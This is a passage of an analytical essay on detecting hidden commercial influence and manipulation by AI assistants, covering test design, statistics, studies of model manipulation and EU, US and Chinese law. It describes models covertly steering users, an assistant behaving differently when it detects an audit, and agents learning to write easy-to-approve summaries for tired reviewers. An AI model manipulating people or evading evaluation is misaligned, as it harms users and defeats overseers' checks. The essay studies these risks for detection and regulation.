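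Asking again would tell her little, because ten answers are too few to distinguish a bias from chance, and an assistant with a memory may take its earlier answers into account. She could compare answers with other users, and a consumer organisation could collect hundreds of recommendations this way. But if 60% of them were for plan B, the insurer could reply that plan B suits 60% of those people. To rule that out, everyone would have to ask the same question with the same details, which the organisation could do itself without the users.

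### What a reviewer can find in the record

The usual safeguard is to have a person check the agent's work, but the first obstacle is the amount of material to check. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, producing a log of 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Maria's assistant compared forty plans and bargained with a sales agent, so its log could easily be longer.

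Passi and Singh also observed a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the result fell within the permitted error and would have passed a check of the output alone. The researchers noticed the problem only when they reviewed the agent's procedure.

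Careful review worked here because a reviewer who knew the laboratory's rule about averaging could see that the agent had broken it. But an assistant that recommends plan B to 60% of people like Maria breaks no rule in any single conversation, so a reviewer could read and understand her whole transcript and correctly find nothing wrong.

The reviewer could ask the agent for its reasons, but Passi and Singh warn that models' accounts of their own steps are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to spot. Tools that examine a model's internal calculations don't yet solve this. In a test described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the tools' output usually included descriptions of both a feature of the prompt and the model's behaviour, but almost never a statement that one had caused the other. An auditor with these tools might see both the commission and the recommendation and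 still have to guess whether the commission had influenced the recommendation.

Reviewers also take shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it ran. Afterwards, many read its plan and assumed that it had followed the plan, accepted code because it passed automatic tests, or skimmed the result. When they didn't know a subject well, some simply trusted the agent. One developer gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident if they agreed. This is a poor way to detect bias, because different agents can share the same bias. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents ran on two models, and all of them fitted the same kind of trend to their data.

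Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and most delegated fairly small tasks, for which a quick look may be enough. Some were much stricter, including one who read and approved every line. But the developers were experienced and were checking work in their own field, whereas Maria is neither an insurance expert nor a software developer.

Reviewing an AI agent's work may make people worse at reviewing it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who supervise automated systems lose practice at the underlying task and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which an agent trained on tired reviewers' approvals learns to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. Critics reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell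 and colleagues answer that a search engine gives people documents to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while its plan is still unfolding. This difference is real, but the paper's argument relies largely on research into other kinds of automation, and it doesn't measure how quickly reviewers of AI agents get worse.

Employers can measure how well a reviewer catches an agent's errors by planting known errors in its output, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. If the reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%, and also reports 30 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, and she missed about 20. The estimate is good only if the planted errors are as easy to spot as the real ones. To test whether she notices a lean toward one option, the employer would have to plant it across a whole batch, such as 200 transcripts in which plan B wins 70% of the time, and see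 whether she mentions it, though most reviewers would have no reason to count how often each plan wins.

### Running one request many times

A lean exists only across many runs, so the simplest way to find one is to make many runs and count. A tester gives the assistant the same description of a customer in a fresh session each time and records which plan it recommends. If p is the share of recommendations that go to plan B in the long run, the number of runs needed to distinguish p from an even split is about

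`n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²`

The figure 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm, so that an even-handed assistant fails the test only 5% of the time. The figure 0.84 gives the tester an 80% chance of catching an assistant that really does lean. For a 60/40 lean, the calculation is

`n = ((0.98 + 0.412) / 0.10)² ≈ 194`

| Lean | Runs needed | Extra recommendations of plan B per million users |
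|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 47 | 200,000 |
| 60/40 | 194 | 100,000 |
| 55/45 | 780 | 50,000 |
| 51/49 | 19,600 | 10,000 |

Detecting a lean half as large takes about four times as many runs. A 51/49 lean would still benefit the insurer, but a tester who stopped after 200 runs would almost certainly miss it.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. If the assistant remembers earlier sessions, 194 runs provide less information than 194 independent ones would. Testers who ask many questions also have to allow for false alarms. With fifty questions and a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, a perfectly even-handed assistant would fail two or three by chance. Reducing the risk to 0.1% per question solves this problem but raises the number of runs per question from 194 to about 420, or 21,000 for all fifty. A program can do the testing without anyone reading the answers.

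Testers need many conversations to detect rare behaviour. On Claude.ai, severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. At that rate, the probability of seeing no such case in n conversations is (1,299 / 1,300)^n, so a tester needs about 3,900 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The conversations would also have to resemble those of real users, since repeated questions about deductibles, for example, would probably not produce any such cases.

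If a check of 3,000 conversations finds no cases of hidden influence, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of finding none (0.999^3,000). At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 cases daily.

Repeated runs can show that an assistant favours plan B, which may raise suspicion of a hidden interest. But plan B may simply be better for the customer in the test, so the runs don't show whether a hidden interest exists or whose it is. They also provide no evidence of a hidden effect, because no real customer takes part.

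### Changing one detail

A tester can investigate why an agent favours one option by using paired prompts, two versions of a request that differ in one respect. For example, one version could attach the commission to plan B and the other to plan C. If B is better for the customer, it is better in both versions, so any difference in the agent's recommendations beyond chance must come from the commission.

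This takes more runs because the tester has to estimate two shares instead of comparing one with a known 50%. To distinguish 60% from 50%, the test needs about 390 runs of each version, or 780 in total. It can also be hard to change only one thing. If the plan that pays the commission always moves to the top of the list as well, the tester can't tell whether the money or the position caused the difference. Testing both positions with both commissions separates the two effects, but it requires four versions.

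Paired prompts are the best way to expose a hidden interest, but the company can use them much better than anyone else because it can edit the system prompt, which outsiders often can't even read. Outsiders can still vary what customers say about themselves. For example, they could send two requests that are identical except that in one the customer mentions worrying about her son, and compare the answers.

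The same method works on an agent's memory. Suppose Maria's assistant has saved a note of a post complaining about plan C. A tester could copy the memory, delete the note from one copy and run the assistant repeatedly with each. If the assistant recommends plan C more often without the note, the note has been influencing Maria, and the tester can try to find out who wrote the post.

That may uncover a hidden source, but only indirectly. A more direct experiment would show people a set of accounts and ask which ones are AI. If half the accounts are AI, people who can't tell will be right half the time, so showing that people are right 60% of the time takes the same 194 independent judgements. However, the question makes people suspicious, so the experiment measures how well they recognise an AI when they are looking for one. Maria isn't looking for one when she asks a forum about inhalers.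 To find hidden accounts on a real platform, investigators have to compare accounts with one another, looking for similar wording and shared posts.

### Measuring what happens to people

To detect a hidden effect, researchers have to study people, and they can't rely on people's own accounts. Anthropic's trial with the farming data is a good model because a coin flip determined which side the agent took, and the researchers could compare what participants chose with what they said about their choices.

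Assigning the agent a definite side also means the experiment needs fewer people. Suppose researchers instead compared a group given an ordinary assistant that recommended plan B 60% of the time with a group given no assistant. If 86% of people followed the advice, plan B's share would rise from 50% to about 57%, and researchers would need about 750 people in each group to detect the difference. If only 60% followed it, the share would rise to 52%, and they would need about 9,800 per group.

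Measuring an agent's lean separately from how readily people follow it takes far fewer resources than measuring both together. Researchers can measure the lean by running the software, and use a trial with an agent that takes sides to measure how readily people follow it. They can then calculate the expected shift, provided that people follow an ordinary assistant as readily as the one in the trial.

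A trial that only compares agents on opposite sides will miss anything both agents do. If the assistant never mentions plan D, whether it is arguing for B or for C, participants in both groups will overlook D. Researchers can detect this by adding a comparison group without an agent. They should assign people to this group at random too, which did not happen in Anthropic's trial. They also have to choose what this group gets instead of an agent. A price list would reveal the omission of plan D, but a human broker who also leaves it out would not.

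A follow-up some weeks later, with no agent present, can help separate people whom the agent persuaded from those who went along with it. It can't do so perfectly, because someone who returns to her earlier view may have been persuaded and then forgotten the agent's arguments.

Follow-up studies need more participants because effects fade. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect on political attitudes shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over several months. The number of participants needed rises with the square of this ratio, so detecting the later effect as reliably as the first would take about 46 times as many people, before allowing for those who don't come back.

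### How often a model tries and how often it succeeds

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these designs. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and rated their view from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to the model for at least five turns or to read a set of cards. In the conversations, the model had a covert goal, such as getting the participant to put more money into the riskier of two funds. The researchers also instructed it to use manipulative techniques with half of these participants, and instead instructed it not to deceive anyone or invent facts with the other half. Afterwards, participants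 rated their view again and had the chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

The cards also gave arguments for only one side, so the experiment measured what a conversation adds to one-sided information. This is a stricter test than comparing a conversation with no information.

The researchers measured how often the model tried to manipulate people by having another model search its replies about public policy for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they gave only the goal. At the lower rate, a conversation with five replies would contain at least one attempt 37% of the time, if replies were independent. But the model always had a side to argue for, so we can't take 8.8% as a rate for everyday use.

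How often it succeeded is a separate question. The table compares the two sets of instructions with the cards.

| Topic | Existing view grew stronger | View changed sides | Agreed to take a further step | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More often with both | More often with both | More often with both | No significant difference |
| Investment | More often with both, most with manipulation | More often with both | No significant difference | More often with both |
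| Supplements | Less often with the goal alone | More often with manipulation | No significant difference | No significant difference |

On public policy, where the researchers counted manipulation attempts, the model made more than three times as many when asked to manipulate, but it was not significantly more successful on any measure. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in participants, while disparaging other groups and sowing doubt about the participant's surroundings were correlated with more. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference. The model may, for instance, have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct the correlations for the number of comparisons.

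An inspector who only counted manipulative phrases could therefore rate a clumsy model as more dangerous than a smooth one. Akbulut and colleagues still think attempts to manipulate matter. They argue that trying to bypass someone's judgement wrongs that person even if it fails, and that developers can measure attempts before releasing a model.

Results from one setting were also a poor guide to others. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and supplements, they were more willing to act but less likely to strengthen their view. The model did worst on supplements, perhaps partly because the cards did unusually well there. Those cards looked like focus-group reviews, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions and search results on the other cards.

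The researchers measured the outcomes in the same session, so they don't know how long the changes lasted. A change of view also doesn't show whether the participant noticed what caused it. The researchers deliberately hid the model's aim, but an experiment on hidden effects would also have to compare how people's views changed with their own accounts of the change.

### Why a test can miss what happens in use

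A test result applies only to the version tested. A developer can replace the model behind Maria's assistant overnight, and the operator can change the system prompt in a minute. A report that takes two months to publish may describe an assistant that no longer exists. Running the same prompts every week would catch most changes, as long as the tester keeps the customers' details and the plans the same.

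The test may also use the wrong customers. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a therapy chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour only in the 2% of users who responded well to it. A random sample of 194 users would include about four of them. Testers therefore need to seek out people who are anxious, lonely or easily pressured, or simulate them, though simulation introduces its own distortions. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced human participants with simulated ones, the model used manipulative techniques more often under both sets of instructions.

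Test accounts usually start with an empty memory, whereas Maria's assistant has months of notes. Her assistant also deals with other agents, and Jenkins and colleagues point out that agents can behave differently together than when researchers evaluate them alone. A small bias in a search result may affect the next tool call and then the advice, and testing the language model by itself would not reveal this.

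Finally, an agent may behave differently when it is being tested, and Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research that reports such differences. Test prompts tend to be tidier than real ones, so a model could respond to them differently even if nobody planned it. An operator could also arrange this deliberately by dropping the commission whenever a request looked like an audit, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to reduce their emissions when the software detected a laboratory test. Testers can make their tests harder to recognise by using ordinary customer accounts and writing the way customers do, including spelling mistakes.

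### Letting outsiders study real conversations

Records of real use avoid these problems, but AI companies hold most of these records. In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot that gave outside researchers a limited view of its records. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026).

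The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person was asking for, and Claude answered them for every conversation. A program then grouped similar answers. The researchers saw descriptions of the groups and the share of conversations in each, but never the conversations themselves. They were free to publish unflattering results. Anthropic could review their work only for accuracy, user privacy, confidential company information and anything that might help people misuse Claude.

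Anthropic's research partners had a good deal of independence, but the company kept some important decisions for itself. According to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), it chose partners it already knew and had the final say on which data to share. It removed or edited groups covering between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study, mainly to avoid describing how users had got round its safeguards.

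None of the three projects studied hidden influence, but one Stanford result is relevant. In nearly three quarters of conversations, people set the direction while Claude assisted. This doesn't rule out hidden influence, because the analysts in the farming trial were also in charge of their work and still chose the agent's side 86% of the time.

A sample of 250,000 is large enough to contain rare cases. At a rate of 0.076%, it would include about 190 conversations with severe potential for reality distortion. Finding them is another matter. Suppose Claude recognises all 190 but wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations:

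`190 / (190 + 2,498) ≈ 7%`

Only 7% of the flagged conversations would be real cases. Researchers would normally read the flagged conversations and discard those flagged by mistake, but the privacy rules prevent that here. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes errors caused by badly worded questions hard to catch. It removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because the wording had probably made them misleading.

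If researchers ask Claude to name a fault in every conversation, it will name one even where it behaved well, so Anthropic recommends including an option such as "nothing notable". The partners tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, which they could read. But people in WildChat use AI more casually, and some questions that worked there failed on Claude's data.

The pilot had other gaps that matter for hidden influence. It excluded business customers and companies that build their own products on Claude, so an assistant like Maria's would not have appeared in it. Each study used a separate random sample, so nobody could follow a person from one month to the next. The data also don't show what would have happened otherwise. For example, if users became more certain of a false belief after flattering replies, they may have been the kind of people who ask for flattery.

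A company could deal with the last problem by changing the assistant for a randomly chosen group of volunteers and giving outsiders only the totals for each group. For example, half of the volunteers might get an assistant that always presents the best argument against its own recommendation. That would combine random assignment with real use, and no outsider would need to read a conversation. The pilot was slow and expensive even without such an experiment, and Anthropic has not yet decided how far to expand it.

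### The privacy cost

The records that could show manipulation are often the ones people most want to keep private. To prove that an assistant exploited Maria's fears about her son, an investigator needs the messages in which she described them. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox of traceability, because the logs needed to hold an agent accountable are also a form of surveillance. A company that keeps them may later use them for something else, and a record of which arguments worked on Maria would help anyone who wanted to influence her again.

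Checking for hidden influence can also reduce reviewers' privacy. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how quickly reviewers approve an agent's actions and whether they still ask questions when the stakes rise, but they admit that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the figures to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed may also delay their approvals just to appear careful.

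Grouping the data reduces the privacy risk to users. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, which calls the pilot's tool by an earlier name, says the tool looks only at broad patterns and never at a particular person. Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the pilot's data. With two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, they could not identify any users, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular piece of open-source software. This is good evidence that the released data were safe. However, the tool protects privacy partly by dropping any group with too few people in it, which makes rare harms harder to study. It could leave out a handful of users who share the same dangerous delusion.

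Jenkins and colleagues propose keeping records in layers, with different rules on who may see each layer and how long it is kept. Maria's assistant could permanently record that it removed plan C from her list, and why. It could encrypt the conversation about her son and delete it after a few months unless she complained. An auditor could then count how often the assistant removed plan C without learning anything about her family.

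Much of the detection doesn't require private conversations. Testers can measure a lean with invented customers, companies can use paired prompts to trace it to a commission, and volunteers can show how far people follow it. Real conversations are most valuable for harms that testers can't easily stage, such as a delusion that grows over several weeks. It would be hard to justify keeping everybody's chats to find a 60/40 lean that 194 runs with an invented customer could reveal.

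## What companies and the law would have to do

If a consumer organisation shows that Maria's assistant recommends plan B more often when plan B pays the commission, the remedy depends on what was hidden from her. If she didn't know an AI was involved, the operator can tell her. If she didn't know whose interest it served, the operator can name its sponsors, or the law can require the operator to put her interests first. If she didn't notice the effect on her own choice, telling her will probably do little, because a warning did not protect people who wrote essays with a biased AI system. In that case, someone has to measure the effect and limit how companies design the agent.

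### Disclosing that an AI is taking part

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has applied to companies that provide AI systems for direct interaction with people. They must design these systems so that people learn, by the start of the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The only general exception is when this is obvious. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU amended the Act in July. Companies got no grace period for this duty. They got one only for putting machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, which became mandatory on 2 December for systems already on the market before August.

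In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets the exception narrowly. It applies only if an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that the other party is an AI. The guidelines list bots on social networks among the systems covered, so the developer of the agent behind "Tom" would have to make it identify itself as an AI. A notice in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". One prominent notice at the start is usually sufficient, but the Commission expects periodic reminders where people are more likely to be misled, as with insurance and health advice, or to become attached, as with companion apps.

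The AI Act never uses the word "agent". Conventus Law reports that the Commission considered adding it through the July amendments and decided against it, so the specific duties for agents come from guidelines, which don't bind the courts. Under these guidelines, a developer who can't tell in advance whether an agent will interact with people must design it to disclose that it is an AI wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

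This leaves out exchanges between AI systems whose output isn't meant to reach a person. The insurer's sales agent might have no duty to identify itself to Maria's assistant if it negotiates only with the assistant. The European Commission partly addresses this by asking agents to tell their owners, at key steps, when they rely on another AI system's output. But an assistant that saved a complaint about plan C without recording its source can't tell Maria that a bot wrote it.

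Since 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Neither this law nor Article 50 will do much about operators who are willing to break the rules and hard to find. Disclosure rules may even help these operators a little, because once most AI accounts carry a label, readers have more reason to assume that an unlabelled account belongs to a person.

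### Proving that an account is human

Websites could instead ask people to prove that they are human. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that governments encourage passkeys, which are login keys stored on a person's device, and other cryptographic proofs. They also warn that millions of people have no formal identity documents, that biometric checks such as iris scans endanger privacy, and that criminals can take over verified accounts.

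Anonymity matters on a patients' forum. Maria might not write about her son's asthma if she had to give the forum her legal name. An issuer could check once that she is a real person and give her a credential that reveals only that, though she would have to trust the issuer.

Even a perfect credential would prove only that a person holds the account, since the broker could verify himself and let his agent write the posts. But if each person could get only one credential per forum, he would have one account instead of five. Proof of humanity would therefore work better against synthetic consensus than against a single hidden source. The broker could still buy or rent other people's accounts, which is a good reason to regulate the companies that sell fake followers and coordinated campaigns, as Schroeder and colleagues also suggest.

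### An observatory for influence campaigns

Schroeder and colleagues also want the United Nations to back an "AI Influence Observatory". Platforms and AI companies would send it anonymised signs of coordination, and independent laboratories would add their own reports. The observatory would issue rapid warnings, ranked by how sure it was of a campaign's origin and how much harm it expected, and keep a public database of confirmed cases. Delegates from member states, engineers and civil society groups would sit on its board.

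The obvious danger is to free expression. People who campaign together for a real cause also post similar messages at similar times, and some of the governments on the board might like to see their opponents labelled as bots. Errors would be common even without bad faith. Suppose that 1% of a million accounts belong to swarms, and that a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the others:

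`9,000 / (9,000 + 19,800) ≈ 31%`

More than two thirds of the flagged accounts would then belong to real people. Schroeder and colleagues accept that false accusations will happen and that some people will use them to discredit opponents.

Others doubt that the threat justifies a new global institution. Lazar and Cuéllar wrote in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (September 2025) that synthetic content had so far been more or less irrelevant to the fate of democracies, which were under pressure from many other directions. They added that changing people's votes is very difficult, and that when one side gains an advantage from a new tool, the other side adopts it by the next election.

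This is a better argument against rapid warnings than against the database. Publishing confirmed cases after careful investigation would cost less and interfere less with live debates. It would also help settle whether Lazar and Cuéllar are still right.

### Disclosing whom the agent works for

According to the European Commission, agents must disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they act. This is straightforward for an insurer's sales agent, but Maria's assistant could truthfully tell her that it acts on her behalf without revealing who pays a commission to the company behind it.

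Consumer law comes closer. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision. An authority doesn't have to prove that a practice actually changed anyone's decision, and even accurate information can count as misleading if its presentation distorts the decision, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* point out. The directive's list of practices that are always unfair includes ranking a product higher in search results for payment without disclosing it, which arguably covers the plan at the top of Maria's list. The directive also lists falsely posing as a consumer, which would cover Tom if he worked for the insurer.

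Disclosure gives Maria a reason to distrust the recommendation, but she still has to guess how much the payment changed it. She might also overlook the notice, as many people overlooked the "Sponsored" links in Tang's experiment. A duty of loyalty would instead require the company to give advice that serves her.

European insurance law already contains something like this. Under the Insurance Distribution Directive of 2016, anyone who distributes insurance must act in the customer's best interests, and intermediaries must disclose whether they receive a commission. Comparison websites count as distributors if customers can buy a policy through them, so the company behind Maria's assistant probably does too. In her case, enforcing existing duties better may matter more than adding new ones. However, companies whose assistants recommend headphones usually have no comparable duty.

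Extending the duty of loyalty to every assistant would be difficult because a person's own interests can conflict. Maria wants low costs, good hospital cover and an end to the paperwork, and no regulator can say exactly how much each should count. It would be easier to define a narrower duty, under which an assistant's recommendation must not change when only the commission changes. Paired prompts can test this without anyone having to decide which plan is best. Companies could still place labelled advertisements beside the answer.

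Rosenberg (2026) would go further. He wants AI agents to tell users whenever they speak for a third party such as a sponsor, and would prefer to outlaw conversational advertising entirely. A complete ban would be simple to explain, but it would remove a source of money for free assistants, and people who can't pay for a subscription would lose most. In the United States it would also face a constitutional challenge, because the First Amendment gives truthful advertising considerable protection. A court would probably ask why a clear label wasn't enough.

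### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act also bans manipulation. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The first proposal covered only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice. The European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

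The ban applies to anyone who sells an AI system, puts it into service or uses it, if three further conditions are all met:

- **Technique:** the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- **Material distortion:** these techniques aim to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or have that effect. The impairment must be appreciable and lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
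- **Significant harm:** that decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission interprets the ban as applying even without intent, although the ban uses the word "purposefully". It says the ban also covers a system that has picked up manipulative techniques from its training text or has learned that they earn good ratings from people, and cites the paper by Carroll and colleagues. One of its examples is a well-being chatbot designed to encourage healthy habits. If the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes some of them to exercise without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack, the provider can't defend itself by saying that it meant well. Manipulative behaviour that is merely incidental is exempt if the company took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was likely.

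To see how much the ban covers, suppose that plan B costs 60 euros a year more than plan C and is no better. In one case, the assistant recommends B to 60% of customers although nobody intended it to. In the other, the operator has told the assistant to favour B, describe itself as independent and conceal the commission.

| Condition | Unintended lean | Concealed commission |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Doubtful, because the assistant gives honest arguments | Probably met, because the assistant misleads customers about its independence |
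| Material distortion | Doubtful, because customers can still weigh the arguments | Arguable, because customers lack a fact they need to judge the advice |
| Significant harm | Probably not met by a loss of 60 euros a year | Probably not met by a loss of 60 euros a year |

The ban probably wouldn't cover either case, though the total loss could still be large. If the lean leads 72,000 more people per million to choose plan B, as in the earlier calculation, together they lose about 4.3 million euros a year. The Commission considers the number of people affected when judging whether harm is significant. But it adds that the effects on individuals must always be material and significant, so many small losses don't seem to count as significant harm, even when combined.

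Suppose instead that the harm is greater. The assistant learns from customers' reactions to frighten hesitant parents, and some of them buy a plan that doesn't cover their child's medicine. They could face bills of several thousand euros, and the ban might then apply even though nobody planned the tactic. A separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. The Commission's examples include a system that exploits older people's reduced cognitive capacity to sell them unnecessary insurance.

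The Commission makes a reasonable case for a high threshold, arguing that a ban with the highest fines in the Act should be narrow and that advertising and personalised recommendations are not manipulative in themselves. Consumer law does not require significant harm, so it can deal with the concealed commission payment. The unintended lean is more likely to fall outside both laws, because the assistant gives honest arguments and nobody has concealed a payment.

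The law is also hard to enforce. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority, but Maria has none because she sees only a sensible recommendation. A consumer organisation that had tested the assistant would have grounds. The European Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include a system that behaves well only while someone is evaluating it. An operator who dropped the commission during audits would therefore take a considerable risk, at least where customers could suffer significant harm.

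### Who would answer for it

If an authority did find a violation, it would have to decide who was responsible. Maria's assistant may run on one company's model, use a second company's price calculator and store its notes with a third. Jenkins and colleagues point out that laws assign duties to particular roles, such as provider or deployer, which don't fit neatly with such a chain. They also list what a person needs to oversee an agent effectively: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. An employee who approves the assistant's final recommendation but can't see what the price calculator received lacks at least the necessary information.

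It would help to make the company that deals with the customer responsible for the whole service. That company could then demand test results from its suppliers by contract, which a customer like Maria can't do. But a small firm may have little bargaining power over the developer of its model, and may be held responsible for a bias it could neither detect nor correct.

Jenkins and colleagues note that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so injured people can claim compensation without proving that the maker was at fault. Member states had to adopt it by 9 December 2026. It covers damaged property, lost data and injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not the money someone loses by buying an overpriced insurance plan.

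### Companion apps in China and California

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services, which imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally, took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 prohibited emotional manipulation and barred providers from making dependence, or control over users' psychology, a design goal. It would also have required providers to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use and to let users leave easily, a duty aimed at manipulative farewells like those De Freitas and colleagues found.

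The draft also prohibited content that endangers national security or spreads rumours. A rule against manipulating users can thus appear in the same document as a rule against political speech. This shows why free-speech advocates are wary of letting governments decide which influence is legitimate, though it doesn't make the provisions on dependence a bad idea.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026 and relies more on disclosure. Operators must say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An earlier version of the bill also targeted unpredictable rewards designed to keep users engaged,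 but legislators removed that provision. A clearly labelled companion that acts hurt when an adult logs off would probably comply. Customer service bots are exempt, so the law wouldn't cover an insurer's agent.

### What developers have undertaken

Some of the companies that build the models have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires them to assess and reduce four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It mentions long conversations and influence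 that people can't reasonably detect.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets capability levels at which the company must consider stronger safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure this capability in their experiments.

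In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, which deals with severe harm. It said it would handle the risk instead through measures such as its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. This is partly reasonable, because a model's influence on people depends heavily on who uses it and for what. But rules for customers don't help to find a bias in the model that no customer asked for. OpenAI also signed the EU code, so it still has to assess harmful manipulation in the models the code covers.

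All three documents deal with large-scale harm, but none commits its company to measuring which insurance plan, medicine or statistical method its models tend to favour. Schroeder and colleagues propose that developers run standardised tests of persuasion before releasing a model and publish the scores. A single score could be misleading, though, because Akbulut and colleagues found that results differed widely between topics and countries. Each such trial also needs thousands of participants. Measuring which options a model favours is much cheaper, and a developer could test fifty common decisions automatically and publish the results with every new version.

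### A ban on closed-loop persuasion

Rosenberg wants to prohibit agents from adapting to people's reactions in order to talk them into something. He would allow it only for medical, health and educational purposes, and only if people had explicitly asked for help with it and opted in. Under this rule, Maria's assistant could not adapt to her reactions to overcome her doubts about plan B, even if it disclosed the commission.

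The rule addresses the central problem, but it would be hard to enforce because good tutors adapt in the same way and differ from manipulators only in their goal. Inspectors could find a goal in a system prompt, but nobody writes down a goal that emerges from training on users' approval. In those cases, a regulator would have to measure effects on people, as with the existing European ban.

The ban would also restrict what people may say and hear. A charity could still send a canvasser to answer each of a householder's doubts, but using a clearly labelled AI agent to do the same would be illegal. Rosenberg's exceptions wouldn't allow Maria to ask an agent to talk her into saving for retirement, even though she might benefit and would know exactly what the agent was doing.

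A more modest rule could limit how much a declared sales or campaign agent may write per minute, since the length and speed of an AI's replies probably explain its advantage over human debaters. Such a limit would be easier to check than a ban on a goal. But it would also slow down honest agents, and it wouldn't affect an assistant that influences people mainly through what it leaves out.

### Agents that present both sides

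Companies could also design agents to give the strongest case against their own recommendations. The experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann offers some support for this, because even a sycophantic chatbot moderated people's choices, probably by raising opposing considerations.

But someone has to decide which options to present. If there are forty plans to choose from, an assistant could argue fairly for and against the three it shows and still leave out the best one. Equal treatment can also mislead. If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, an agent that gives each answer the same space makes a settled question look open.

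Asking for neutrality in specific respects is more realistic. The assistant could state how it ranked the plans, for example by expected yearly cost, and let Maria change the ranking. It could also list the plans it excluded, with a reason for each. Maria won't read all 37 entries, but she can check whether her sister's plan is among them, and a consumer organisation can check the rest.

An agent could also satisfy a rule to present both sides by raising only a feeble objection. A randomised trial can detect this even when a count of the arguments can't. The trial would randomly assign which side the agent favours. If that side still determines as many of people's choices as it did before the rule, the objections have done little to protect them. Such trials are too expensive to run on every product, so regulators would have to reserve them for assistants that have very many users or are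 used for high-stakes decisions.

### Recording a view before asking

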